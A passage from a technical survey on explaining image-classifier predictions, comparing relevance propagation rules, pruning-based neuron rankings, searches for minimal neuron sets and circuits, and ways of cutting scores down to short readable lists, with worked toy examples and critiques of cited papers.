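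CRP can also show that channels with similar activations affect a class in opposite ways. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that all responded to buttons. For images of remote controls, the two channels that responded to round buttons had positive relevance, while a channel that responded to keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For laptops, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little or no relevance for either class but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

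The z⁺ rule can't reveal this pattern. If every layer above the channels used it, a positive class logit would give every channel a relevance of zero or more. The keyboard channel would then look unimportant for "remote control", even though it helps the network rule that class out.

Researchers can also sum relevance over only part of an image. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph from the class "safe" with a watermark across it, and ranked channels by their relevance within the watermark. The top channels responded to white strokes, like those in written characters. When they zeroed the 20 highest-ranked channels one after another, they found that the channels supported the prediction but were not decisive. One of these channels was also relevant for classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose images contain similar watermarks. The same channel helped detect whiskers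 for the class "puma", so removing it from the network could damage legitimate predictions.

The watermark experiment tests a CRP ranking by intervention, but only on one image. Most of the other evidence from Achtibat and colleagues consists of examples and does not compare LRP rules.

### Settings that improve heatmaps

Pahde and colleagues tested how γ affects heatmaps from VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided the network into early, middle and late convolutional layers and the fully connected layers, and tried six values of γ from 0 to 10 in each group. With and without canonisation, this made 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 settings. They measured several qualities of the heatmaps:

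- **Faithfulness:** how quickly the class score falls when the most relevant image regions are blurred first.
- **Localisation:** how much of the relevance lies inside a box drawn around the object.
- **Complexity:** how far the relevance is concentrated in a few pixels.
- **Robustness:** how little the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.
- **Randomisation:** how much the heatmap changes when a different class is the target.

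Faithfulness, localisation and complexity each had a different best setting, so no single setting was best for heatmaps in general. But all three were better with a high γ in the early layers, where it reduced noise. Robustness depended mainly on γ in the early layers, and randomisation mainly on γ in the fully connected layers.

Localisation is a poor measure of faithfulness when a network relies on the background. If a classifier recognises dumbbells partly by the arms holding them, a faithful heatmap will show relevance outside the box around the dumbbell and score lower on localisation.

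The advice to use a high γ in early layers doesn't apply to neuron rankings in late layers, because rules in early layers don't affect the relevance of later ones. The randomisation result matters more for these rankings, because the fully connected layers affect the relevance of every convolutional channel. Pahde and colleagues also tested Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to using the z⁺ rule in every layer. On VGG-16 it had the worst possible randomisation score, 1.00, meaning its heatmaps barely changed with the class. EpsilonPlus scored 0.54 after canonisation.

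Pahde and colleagues advise caution with this measure because a heatmap may change little between classes simply because it focuses on the only object in the photograph. But a ranking of the neurons critical to a class has to depend on the class, so the result is a reason not to use the z⁺ rule throughout the network.

Larger comparisons of heatmap methods do not settle which LRP settings to use. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 methods, including LRP, on 20 measures. Klein, Lüth and colleagues chose each method's settings by looking at the heatmaps, partly to avoid favouring any of the measures. Their LRP scores therefore come from settings that produced good-looking heatmaps, and other settings may be more faithful.

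Klein and colleagues also point out a flaw in the usual complexity measures. All three that they use treat each pixel separately, so scattered single pixels score better than one compact region of the same object. They therefore expect LRP to score well, even where a person would find another method's heatmap easier to read. At the pixels of a ReLU network, the basic rule computes gradient times input. Measures of the same quality often ranked this method differently, and their rankings agreed significantly more than random ones in only about 27% of cases.

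Klein and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages a method's scores over noisy copies of an image, noticeably reduced the complexity of heatmaps but did not substantially improve their faithfulness.

People's judgements of clarity can also be misleading. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, only one of which relied on a black border around the image, then asked 25 participants per explanation method whether the border had affected a prediction. Heatmaps from integrated gradients and ordinary LRP received the highest clarity ratings, yet participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Those who saw CRP explanations rated them the least clear, but recognised the border's influence in 89% of the cases where it was present and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the others. The CRP explanations also included example images for each channel, so the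 study doesn't isolate the effect of the channel heatmaps.

### Ranking filters for removal

Pruning tests a neuron ranking directly, because removing the lowest-ranked filters should do little harm if the ranking is right. To rank filters, Yeom and colleagues applied the z⁺ rule in every layer. They started each backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit, so that images would count equally whether the network classified them confidently or not. They then summed the relevance within each filter.

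One experiment pruned ImageNet networks to specialise them to three randomly chosen classes, without retraining. It compared LRP with weight magnitude, gradients and a Taylor score, which estimates how much the loss would change if a filter were removed. The scores were computed from ten images per class. At some pruning levels, the networks pruned by LRP were far more accurate. The largest lead over the Taylor score was 9.6% on VGG-16, 61.8% on ResNet-18 and 51.8% on ResNet-50.

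Retraining after each round of pruning narrowed the differences. With 55% of the filters removed from a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 15 kinds of scene, accuracy was 85.4% with LRP and between 78.7% and 80.3% with the other scores. Results without retraining are a better test of an explanation, because retraining lets the remaining filters compensate for the missing ones.

Yeom and colleagues also checked which neurons each score selected in small fully connected networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, trained to classify artificially generated points in a plane. The 250 neurons that LRP ranked highest overlapped with the Taylor score's top 250 by only 31% to 39%, depending on the dataset. When they recomputed the scores from different sets of ten points per class, LRP's top 250 overlapped by 93% to 94%, compared with 46% to 51% for the Taylor score. LRP's complete rankings were much less stable,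 with an average rank correlation of about 0.15. LRP is therefore repeatable enough to select a short list of neurons, though not to order all 3,000. The short list could still be inaccurate, because the z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions every time.

### Tuning the rules for removal

Yeom and colleagues left open whether other LRP rules would work better for pruning. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues searched for the best rules by dividing each network into four parts, trying different rules in each, and measuring accuracy as they removed up to 95% of the filters. They compared the result with the z⁺ rule Yeom and colleagues used and with a composite earlier researchers recommended for faithful heatmaps.

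The table shows the largest share of filters that could be removed under each ranking while the network kept at least 95% of its original accuracy on three ImageNet classes. The figures have a margin of about 3 points.

| Network | Rules tuned for removal | Composite for faithful heatmaps | z⁺ in every layer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 26% | 23% | 21% | 6% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 28% | 23% | 17% | 5% |
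| ResNet-18 | 41% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 45% | 27% | 5% |

Rules chosen for faithful heatmaps were almost as good as tuned rules on the ResNets and slightly worse on the VGG networks. The z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions, was much worse on the ResNets. For these convolutional classifiers, avoiding such a rule matters more than tuning the rest of the composite.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found that using the epsilon rule in all convolutional layers worked well across these networks. They describe the heatmap composite as using the z⁺ rule in the fully connected layers and the epsilon rule everywhere else. If that description is correct, both settings use the same rule in the convolutional layers, which would explain why they perform so similarly. The search did not tune γ, so it doesn't show whether the γ settings Pahde and colleagues found for heatmaps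 would also suit rankings.

The epsilon rule's success is surprising because the rule tends to produce noisy heatmaps. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues suggest that relevance is less noisy in the middle of a network than at the pixels, and that summing it over a whole channel cancels more of the noise. A noisy heatmap is therefore a weak reason to reject a rule for ranking channels.

The gap between the settings that suit heatmaps and those that suit ranking neurons was wider in a vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention instead of convolutions. Accuracy after removing neurons from its linear layers, averaged across all pruning levels, was 0.87 with tuned rules, 0.83 with the epsilon rule alone and 0.75 with a composite designed for faithful heatmaps.

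The two pruning papers' results for gradient times activation seem to conflict. In the later paper, the epsilon rule did better than the z⁺ rule, and with a small ε it is nearly the same as gradient times activation for the logit. In the earlier paper, the Taylor score, which is gradient times activation for the loss, did much worse than the z⁺ rule. A few uncertain images can dominate a score based on the loss, just as they can when the target is a probability, so the earlier result may be due more to the choice of the loss as the target than to the propagation rule.

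These experiments remove the lowest-ranked filters first. Pruning 41% of ResNet-18's 4,800 filters leaves more than 2,800, and even the most severe pruning, at 95%, leaves 240. Success at 41% shows that the ranking can identify dispensable filters, but not that the top 20 are in the right order or that they could support a prediction alone.

### Keeping neurons that count against a class

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues also tested whether to remove filters with negative relevance first or those with relevance near zero. Pruning worked best when they computed both positive and negative relevance and removed the filters nearest zero first. Filters that lower a class's score are therefore worth keeping. This supports ranking filters by the absolute value of their relevance, using a propagation rule that preserves negative contributions.

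A filter with near-zero relevance can still be important to the prediction. The basic rule gives neurons 1 and 2 in the four-neuron network zero relevance, so this procedure would remove them first, although together they supply most of the logit.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues average each filter's relevance over images of all the chosen classes and then take the absolute value. A filter like the keyboard detector, which has positive relevance for laptops and negative relevance for remote controls, could therefore average close to zero and be among the first removed, even though it helps to separate the two classes. Averaging within each class before taking the absolute value would keep the filter on both classes' lists.

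## Searching for a small set of neurons directly

Methods usually rank neurons and keep the top few, but these may not be the best set of that size, because a neuron's contribution depends on which others are kept. Some methods therefore search directly for a small set of neurons that can reproduce the prediction together.

The four-neuron network has only six pairs of neurons, so checking them all is easy. The table shows the class logit for each pair when the network keeps that pair and sets the other two neurons to zero. With all four neurons kept, the logit is 2.8.

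| Pair kept | Class logit | Share of the full logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 89% |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 4 | 2.3 | 82% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 | 71% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 29% |

Neurons 1 and 2 have the highest Shapley values, but four of the other five pairs keep more of the logit. Single removal and gradient times activation both rank neurons 3 and 4 highest, and that pair keeps the least of the logit.

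The search also has more than one good answer. Suppose a selection has to keep at least 80% of the logit, or 2.24. No single neuron keeps that much, but four pairs do, each combining neuron 1 or 2 with neuron 3 or 4. Every neuron is in only two of these pairs. A full answer would list all four pairs, but a search normally returns only one and doesn't indicate that the others would do as well.

For necessity, neurons 1 and 2 are the right pair, because removing them lowers the logit by 2, more than removing any other pair. A step-by-step search can miss this pair. At each step, Zhou and colleagues removed the neuron whose removal did the most damage. In this example, their method would remove neuron 3 and then neuron 4, which lowers the logit by only 0.8 in total.

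Real layers have too many possible sets of neurons to check them all. A layer of 512 channels has more than 10³⁵ possible sets of 20. Search methods therefore have to take shortcuts, and none of the methods below is guaranteed to find the best set.

### Gates learned for one image

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, turned the search into an optimisation problem. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, describe the method as multiplying each neuron's activation by a gate λⱼ ≥ 0 and choosing the gates for one image to minimise

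L(original output, gated output) + γ · Σⱼ λⱼ.

The first term penalises any change in the output. The second is a sparsity penalty that pushes gates towards zero, and γ sets the balance between them. The neurons whose gates stay open form the critical path for that image. In VGG-16, about 87% of the gates could close without changing the prediction, and the critical paths differed between classes.

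Gates replace a choice among an enormous number of sets with a smooth problem that gradient descent can handle, but the solution depends on where the search starts. In the four-neuron network, the capped term stays at its maximum as long as λ₁ + λ₂ is at least 1, and the penalty depends only on the same sum. Gates of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are therefore equally good. If both gates start at 1, a small penalty lowers them together to (0.5, 0.5). If they start at 0.9 and 0.2, they end at 0.85 and 0.15, which makes neuron 1 look far more important than neuron 2 even though the two are interchangeable.

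The gates have no upper limit, so the optimisation can raise a neuron's activation above its original value for the image. A low value of the objective means the gated network gives nearly the same output as the original with few open gates. It doesn't show that the set is the smallest possible, or that the original network produced its output the same way.

### Same output, different neurons

Khakzar and colleagues showed that a pruned network may rely on activity that never occurred in the original network. Removing an active neuron changes the inputs to later layers, which can switch on neurons that output zero on the image before pruning. They call these neurons dead.

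A search for a small set of neurons can preserve the class logit by keeping a neuron that was inactive on the original image. Let s be a stripe detector that outputs 1 on a zebra photograph, let d = ReLU(1 − s), and let the class logit be s + d. On the photograph, d is 0 and the logit is 1. Setting s to zero raises d to 1, so the logit stays at 1. A search that keeps one neuron could therefore keep d, which responds to missing stripes, and still match the original output exactly.

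To test how far pruning can go wrong, Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm designed to keep neurons that were inactive in the original network. It scores every neuron by the absolute value of gradient times activation, removes the lowest-scoring active neuron, recomputes the scores and repeats. Inactive neurons are spared because they may become active as others are removed. The researchers ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the neurons were left. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the original network.

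That figure shows what preserving the output allows, not what normal pruning does. The result for learned gates is more telling because nobody designed them to fail. When all gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the top tenth of neurons had been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the selections moved much further from the neurons that were active on the image. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that the starting value of 1 explains why Wang and colleagues found meaningful paths, although the 2018 paper does not discuss that choice.

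They also looked at what the selected neurons respond to. For a photograph of figs, they restricted the network to 2% of its neurons and synthesised an image that maximised its output. When the neurons were selected by pruning, the image was noise, unless the pruning gates started at 1. For a bird photograph, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer was unrelated to the bird under most pruning methods, but when the gates started at 1, it was one that responds to feathers. These are single examples, but they are consistent with the counts of silent neurons.

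### Going back to contributions

Khakzar and colleagues instead select neurons by their contribution to the original output. They measure contribution with two familiar scores, the absolute value of gradient times activation and integrated gradients from a zero baseline with 50 steps. They rank neurons from all layers together and keep the top fraction. For the fig photograph, the network restricted to these neurons produced an image of figs. The top neuron for the bird responds to its eye.

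Both scores multiply by the activation, so a silent neuron always gets zero. Silent neurons are therefore excluded by definition, and their absence is not evidence that the selected neurons are a good set. In the four-neuron network, for example, the two scores select the two pairs that keep the least of the logit. The remedy avoids neurons that the original network never used, but it brings back the problem of redundancy.

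In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) had already pruned networks for single images using the gradient-times-activation score. They counted each position in a channel's map as a separate neuron. About half of these neurons could be removed without changing the output, presumably because many were already inactive. Removing 70% of them from ResNet-50 changed the output by 15% on average, and removing more than 80% changed it a lot.

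The 2021 paper also proves that its selected paths are locally linear, meaning that the output is an exactly linear function of the pixels within some small distance of the image. The proof freezes every unselected neuron at its original value instead of setting it to zero, and requires only that the selected neurons are active. A random set of active neurons would also be locally linear under these conditions, so local linearity does not show that a path is critical.

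In practice, the selected neurons are used to make a pixel heatmap, which is the gradient through those neurons alone. Khakzar and colleagues tested the heatmap by deleting the highest-ranked pixels, retraining the network on the damaged images and measuring its accuracy. Lower accuracy means that the deleted pixels were ones the network needed. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve for CIFAR-10 and for Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs. Grad-CAM is a common heatmap method that uses the last convolutional layer.

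| Heatmap | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Gradient × input on pixels | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Path selected by gradient × activation | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Path selected by integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Scoring neurons gave clearly better heatmaps than scoring pixels with the same formulas, and did about as well as Grad-CAM. But Khakzar and colleagues excluded heatmaps from pruned paths because they considered those heatmaps meaningless, so the table does not compare ways of selecting neurons. The ResNet-50 paths also contained 30% of the neurons, far too many for a person to inspect.

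### Removing channels until none can go

If all the candidates come from one layer, removing some cannot wake others, because channels in the same layer do not feed each other. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, search the last convolutional layer in this way. They borrow a technique called delta debugging, which programmers use to cut an input down to a small part that still makes a program fail. Here the thing to preserve is the predicted class of one image:

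1. Divide the current channels into two groups.
2. Set one group to zero. If the predicted class stays the same, discard the group and return to step 1 with the remaining channels. Otherwise restore it and try the next group.
3. If no group can go, divide the channels into twice as many groups and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when every group is a single channel and removing any one of them changes the prediction.

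Khadka and colleagues call the result 1-minimal. The search can remove large groups of irrelevant channels with a single test, so in good cases it needs on the order of M·log M tests for M channels, though bad cases take on the order of M².

The explanation this search finds can depend on the arbitrary order in which the neurons are listed. Suppose the four-neuron network must keep a logit of at least 2.24. With the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the search cannot discard either half, so it tries single neurons. It discards neuron 1, which leaves a logit of 2.8, then discards neuron 4 and stops at neurons 2 and 3. With the list 2, 1, 4, 3, the same steps discard neuron 2 and then neuron 3, and the search stops at neurons 1 and 4. This second explanation includes neuron 4 even though that neuron is equally active for every class.

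The search guarantees that the remaining channels preserve the predicted class and that no single one can be removed without losing it. The set may not be the smallest possible, as Khadka and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the condition were a logit of at least 0.8, neurons 3 and 4 would be a 1-minimal pair even though neuron 1 alone gives 2.0. If channels interact, it may also be possible to remove two together when neither can be removed alone.

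A 1-minimal set can also miss the most important channel. Suppose four channels add 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival. If the search tests them one at a time in that order, it removes the first (leaving a lead of 3), the second (2) and the third (1), and keeps only the fourth. The explanation is then one of the three weakest channels, and the class wins by 1 instead of 6. This can happen because the search doesn't remove weak channels first and checks only which class wins. Testing channels in order of increasing contribution would be an easy improvement.

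For networks like ResNet-50, where one fully connected layer follows average pooling, Khadka and colleagues use a faster version that tests each channel only once. They state that the guarantee still holds because the channels do not interact, but this is not true in general. Suppose three channels add 2, 2 and −3 to the lead, for a total of 1. Removing either of the first two would make the lead −1, so the search keeps both. Removing the third raises the lead to 4, so the search removes it. Either of the first two could now be removed as well, but the search does not test them again. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would restore the guarantee.

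The experiments evaluate heatmaps made from the selected channels, each weighted by how much removing it lowers the class logit. On 2,000 ImageNet images and three networks with this kind of output layer, replacing the image with its heatmap reduced the network's confidence by 0.139 on average, compared with 0.151 for the next-best method. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the heatmaps scored 0.263 for overlap with radiologists' boxes, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.181 for the next-best method. These results are good for heatmaps, but they don't show how much the list of channels would change if the search ran in another order.

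### Selection as a statistical problem

*NeuCEPT* works at the class level and does not modify the network. It records a layer's activations and the class output over many images of the class, then searches for the output's Markov blanket. This is the smallest set of neurons in the layer such that, once their activations are known, the remaining neurons provide no further information about the output.

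*NeuCEPT* finds the output's Markov blanket in each layer separately. Ideally, it would work backwards, finding the output's blanket in the last hidden layer, then the blanket of those neurons in the layer before, and so on, but that is computationally intractable. The paper proves that the output's blanket in each layer is part of the set the full procedure would find there, so a precision guarantee for the blanket also holds for that set.

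The guarantee comes from a statistical technique called Model-X knockoffs. For each neuron j, the technique generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other neurons but no information of its own about the output. It then computes an importance score for the neuron and its copy and takes the difference, Wⱼ. For a neuron outside the blanket, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The method selects the neurons with Wⱼ ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

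(1 + number of neurons with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of neurons with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

(*NeuCEPT* omits the minus sign from the first condition, apparently by mistake.) On average, at most a fraction q of the selected neurons then lies outside the blanket. The precision is p = 1 − q.

This is better evidence than a correlation between activation and class. The neurons in a layer jointly determine the output, so a neuron that later layers don't use adds no information about the output once the others are known, however strongly it responds. The search would leave out the grass detector that fires on zebra photographs if the network did not use it to predict the zebra class.

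The guarantee can make the explanation harder to read. The numerator is at least 1, so a nonempty list must contain at least ten neurons for a precision of 0.9 and at least 50 for 0.98. *NeuCEPT* used precisions from 0.9 to 0.98 on a small digit network, 0.4 to 0.8 on a VGG network for CIFAR-10, and 0.6 on Inception-v3, where up to 40% of the selected neurons may be false on average. For display, it cut the Inception-v3 selections to five neurons in one layer and three in another. It also combined 50 runs to get stable results. The proof covers the full list from one run, not the shortened or combined lists.

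Precision also doesn't measure how many members of the blanket the method misses, or how much each member matters. If the logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's channels, every channel with a non-zero weight, whether 0.001 or 10, belongs to the blanket unless its activation is constant or determined by the other channels.

The proof also assumes that the joint distribution of the activations is known, but in practice it has to be estimated. It further assumes that the blanket is unique, which fails when two neurons are exact duplicates, because either copy makes the other uninformative. *NeuCEPT* can group highly correlated neurons and use one to represent the group, which is reasonable as long as the reader knows that it stands for several neurons.

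Using only images of the class causes a more basic problem. A stripe detector that outputs 1 on every zebra photograph and 0 on every other image would give no information about how zebra photographs differ, so the method would leave it out, even if it were the main reason the network predicts "zebra".

The method finds neurons that separate different ways of reaching the same prediction, which is its stated purpose. In Inception-v3, it picked out a neuron that was not among the most active for "goldfish" but distinguished photographs of one fish from those of a shoal. In CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, it led to a group of 150 positive predictions, of which 36.7% were correct, compared with 60.6% of all positive predictions.

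*NeuCEPT* also tested its selections on a network that had first learned to recognise ten digits and then to label them only as even or odd. The network therefore probably still processed the five even digits differently from one another. Grouping images by the activations of the ten selected neurons recovered the original digits best with five groups. In another test, noise that mostly spared the selected neurons usually harmed predictions less than noise that spared neurons chosen by gradient-based scores. This result is some evidence that the selected neurons are sufficient for the prediction, though it comes from small networks.

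### From sets of neurons to class circuits

Unlike a set of neurons, a circuit includes the connections between neurons, and its target can be a feature instead of a class. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for Interpretable, Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, used pruning to find subnetworks that preserve a feature inside a convolutional network. Such a subnetwork could help explain how the network detects stripes, but testing whether stripes matter for the "zebra" prediction is a separate step. The objection about silent neurons applies here too, since a subnetwork could preserve the feature's response by a route the full network does not use.

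Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched for class circuits in vision transformers. A transformer's attention heads and small fully connected blocks add their outputs to a shared running total, which later components take as input. Żukowska and colleagues treated each link from one component to a later one as an edge and searched for a small set of edges that preserves recognition of a class.

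Their method uses two versions of each image: the original, and a copy in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. The search tries the edges in turn, replacing each edge's value with its value from the second image. If this barely changes the class logit, the search removes the edge and continues with the smaller circuit. Each decision therefore takes earlier removals into account, which selecting from the top of a ranking does not. They used 128 correctly classified images per class and set the threshold so that circuits kept more than 80% of the original performance.

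On a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a sequential search found circuits that recognised their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges. Ranking edges by integrated gradients required about ten times as many for similar accuracy. This is good evidence that a sequential search can work better than ranking, although it takes much more computation because it has to test every edge at least once.

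The accuracy figures cover only images of the target class, so a circuit that favoured that class on every image would also score well. However, combining the circuits of two classes gave a network that could tell the two apart without more training, which makes such a bias less likely. The circuits can also omit background evidence, because the original and replacement images share the same background and edges that carry only background evidence therefore look unimportant. If a network recognises ski resorts partly by the snow around the skiers, a circuit found this way could leave out the edges that respond to the snow.

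Repeated searches for the same class, with different samples of images, found different circuits. The overlap between circuits (edges in both divided by edges in either) was 0.6 to 0.8. At an overlap of 0.6, two circuits of equal size each share 75% of their edges with the other. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network and suggest treating the result as a distribution over plausible circuits. Redundancy is a likely cause, as the four-neuron network shows, but the choice of images and the order of the search could also contribute. Reporting how often each edge appears over many runs would be more informative than reporting one circuit.

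### Paths that cancel

A neuron with little net effect can still be part of strong computations that offset each other. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) measure these computations by scoring whole paths from a pixel through one neuron in each layer to the output. A path's contribution is the product of the gradients along its links, multiplied by the change in the pixel and integrated as the image moves from a baseline to its actual values. A neuron's conductance is the sum of the contributions of all paths through it.

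Liu and colleagues studied a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. One first-layer neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. The neuron connects to that logit through 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths across the next two layers. Many of these paths made large positive or negative contributions that nearly cancelled out.

When a search removes neurons in sequence, cancellation can make the order of removal affect which neurons it keeps. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the logit through one later neuron and subtracts 5 through another. If the search tests the earlier neuron first, removing it leaves the logit unchanged, so the search discards it. If the search has already removed the later neuron that carries the subtraction, removing the earlier neuron lowers the logit by 5, so the search keeps it.

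The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so Liu and colleagues find the strongest ones without listing them all. Their algorithm extends partial paths one neuron at a time, always choosing the partial path with the highest upper limit on the strength of its completions. It accepts a complete path once its strength is at least as high as every remaining limit. The algorithm worked on a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths, but its running time has no worst-case guarantee.

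Explanations made of paths are not necessarily shorter than explanations made of neurons. For the neuron that was active on 3s, the fraction of paths needed to reproduce its effects was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of later neurons needed. But there are 128 times as many paths as neurons in a layer, so the number of items to read is roughly the same. The algorithm also ranks each path separately by absolute contribution. If the two strongest paths contribute 5 and −5, they cancel, and together they account for none of the output.

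## Turning scores into a short list that people can read

Scoring a layer of 512 channels on 1,000 images of a class gives 512,000 numbers, while a published explanation may name ten neurons. To produce this short list, a method has to combine the scores across images, decide how to compare layers if it uses several, and choose where to cut off the ranking. Each step can change which neurons the reader sees, even if every score is correct.

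### Combining the images

Most methods average each neuron's score over the images, average its rank, or count the images on which it is among the top k. These can all select different neurons, as in this example with four neurons and five images:

| Neuron | Scores on images 1 to 5 | Mean score | Mean rank | Times in top 1 | Times in top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
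| B | 0, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |

If the list has room for only one neuron, choosing by mean score gives A, by mean rank gives C, and by number of first places gives B. Choosing by number of top-two places also gives C, which never ranks first.

The mean reflects the size of each score. If the scores in a layer add up to the logit on each image, their means add up to the average logit, so a reader can see what share the listed neurons cover. But a single unusual image can put a neuron like A at the top. Counting limits the influence of any one image but ignores whether a neuron came first by a little or a lot. A neuron with a high mean and a low count probably matters for only a few images, which is worth telling the reader.

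Real rankings often agree more than these do. Selvaraju and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.817 between images of the same class, which suggests that the method of combining images matters less for gradient scores in a late layer. But that correlation covers every channel in the layer, so the top ten could still differ.

*Certified Circuits* deals with unusual images by repeating the selection on random subsets of the example images. For vision models, it deletes each image with a probability of 0.6 by default. It keeps a channel only if the selection is consistent enough across subsets (the default threshold is 0.95), and otherwise abstains. Neuron A would fail this test because its mean falls to almost zero whenever image 1 is missing.

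### Comparing layers

Suppose the neurons in one layer have scores of (10, 9, 1) and those in another have scores of (0.2, 0.01, 0.01). The top three raw scores all come from the first layer. Dividing each layer's scores by its maximum gives (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.05, 0.05), which puts one neuron from the second layer in the top three. Dividing by each layer's total instead gives (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.91, 0.045, 0.045), which ranks that neuron first.

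Dividing each score by the highest in its layer gives every layer a neuron with a score of 1, even a layer whose neurons all have negligible effects. Without normalisation, a single threshold can keep most neurons in one layer and almost none in another. *Class-based Quantization for Neural Networks* (2022) scored the filters of a small VGG network by how many of the ten CIFAR-10 classes they matter for, and found that the distribution of scores differed between layers, with one layer having more filters that mattered for many classes.

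Class-specific scores tend to favour late layers. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that filters in the high layers of a VGG-16 strongly prefer particular classes. A short list of the neurons with the strongest preferences across the whole network would therefore include few early neurons, although the late neurons can't work without the early ones.

Applying a separate cutoff to each layer suits a reader who wants to follow the prediction from edges to objects, because every layer then has a place in the explanation, even if its top neurons have little effect. A single cutoff for the whole network is better for finding the few neurons whose removal would most damage the prediction, provided that scores are comparable between layers.

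### A number, a fraction or a threshold

One layer might have scores of (10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), while all ten neurons in another score 1. Keeping the top five adds four minor neurons to the first layer's list and arbitrarily omits half of the second layer. Keeping every neuron with at least half of the top score gives one neuron for the first layer and ten for the second. This describes both layers better, but a page designer can't know the list's length in advance.

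For a single ranking without ties, keeping the neurons that score above a threshold is interchangeable with keeping a fixed number of top-scoring neurons. *IBCircuit* (2026), which finds circuits in language models, calculates its threshold from the maximum number of components to keep. The two rules differ only when the same threshold or number is applied to several layers or classes.

Methods commonly keep a small, fixed number of neurons. *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (2018) labels image patches for the top five neurons. *EXP-CAM* (2025) keeps the k most strongly activated channels in each convolutional block. It describes the resulting subcircuit as minimal and sufficient for the prediction, though ranking by activation does not by itself ensure either property.

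The cut-off can also affect comparisons between classes. *CHIP* (2019) counts the important channels that three classes share in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, once among each class's top ten and once among all channels with at least a thousandth of the highest score. Two classes could share none of their top ten channels but many under the second rule, so any claim that they use different neurons needs to include the cut-off.

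### Cutting by share of activation

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that draws a graph of the important channels for each ImageNet class, using nine layers of InceptionV1. The tool takes each channel's maximum activation on an image. Hohman and colleagues considered recording the top k channels per image, but this would include weak channels when one channel dominates and omit strong ones when many are similarly active.

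Summit instead divides the activations in a layer by their total and records channels, strongest first, until they account for 3% of it. A channel's importance for a class is the number of the class's images on which Summit records it. In a layer of 500 equally active channels, this rule would record 15. If the strongest channel had 2% of the total and the next had 1%, it would record only those two. (The paper's formula stops before the sum exceeds 3%, while its description in words stops just after, so the two can differ by one channel.)

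To build the graph, Summit links each channel to the five channels in the previous layer that influence it most. It divides each layer's importance counts by the layer's maximum and uses the results as starting values for PageRank, an algorithm that scores the points in a graph by their links. Without this division, the first and last layers would score too low because they have only one neighbouring layer. In each layer, Summit then selects channels from the highest score down until they account for 7.5% of the layer's total PageRank score.

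Hohman and colleagues explain both percentages by noting that the values roughly follow a power law, with a few high values and many low ones. This is a good reason to cut by share instead of by number, but it does not explain why the share should be 3% or 7.5%. If ten channels had 60% of a layer's activation, a 3% cut would stop at the first of them. They also report, without figures, that they saw few differences between settings as the number of images grew. More images make the counts less noisy, but a 3% cut and a 30% cut would still measure different things.

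The cut also makes the number of channels in the graph harder to interpret. In one late layer, "strawberry" has a few large channels and "drum" has many smaller ones. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the layer already has specific strawberry detectors but combines several detectors to recognize a drum. But the graph would look the same if both classes used many channels and strawberry photographs activated a few of them more strongly.

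Hohman and colleagues removed five channels by hand, all from the first two of the nine layers. These channels were highly active for many classes but responded to features with no clear meaning, such as the frame of the image. Neuron 4 in the four-neuron network has the same problem, and a selectivity score would remove it automatically. Removing the five channels makes the graph easier to read, but Hohman and colleagues did not test whether the classifier uses them.

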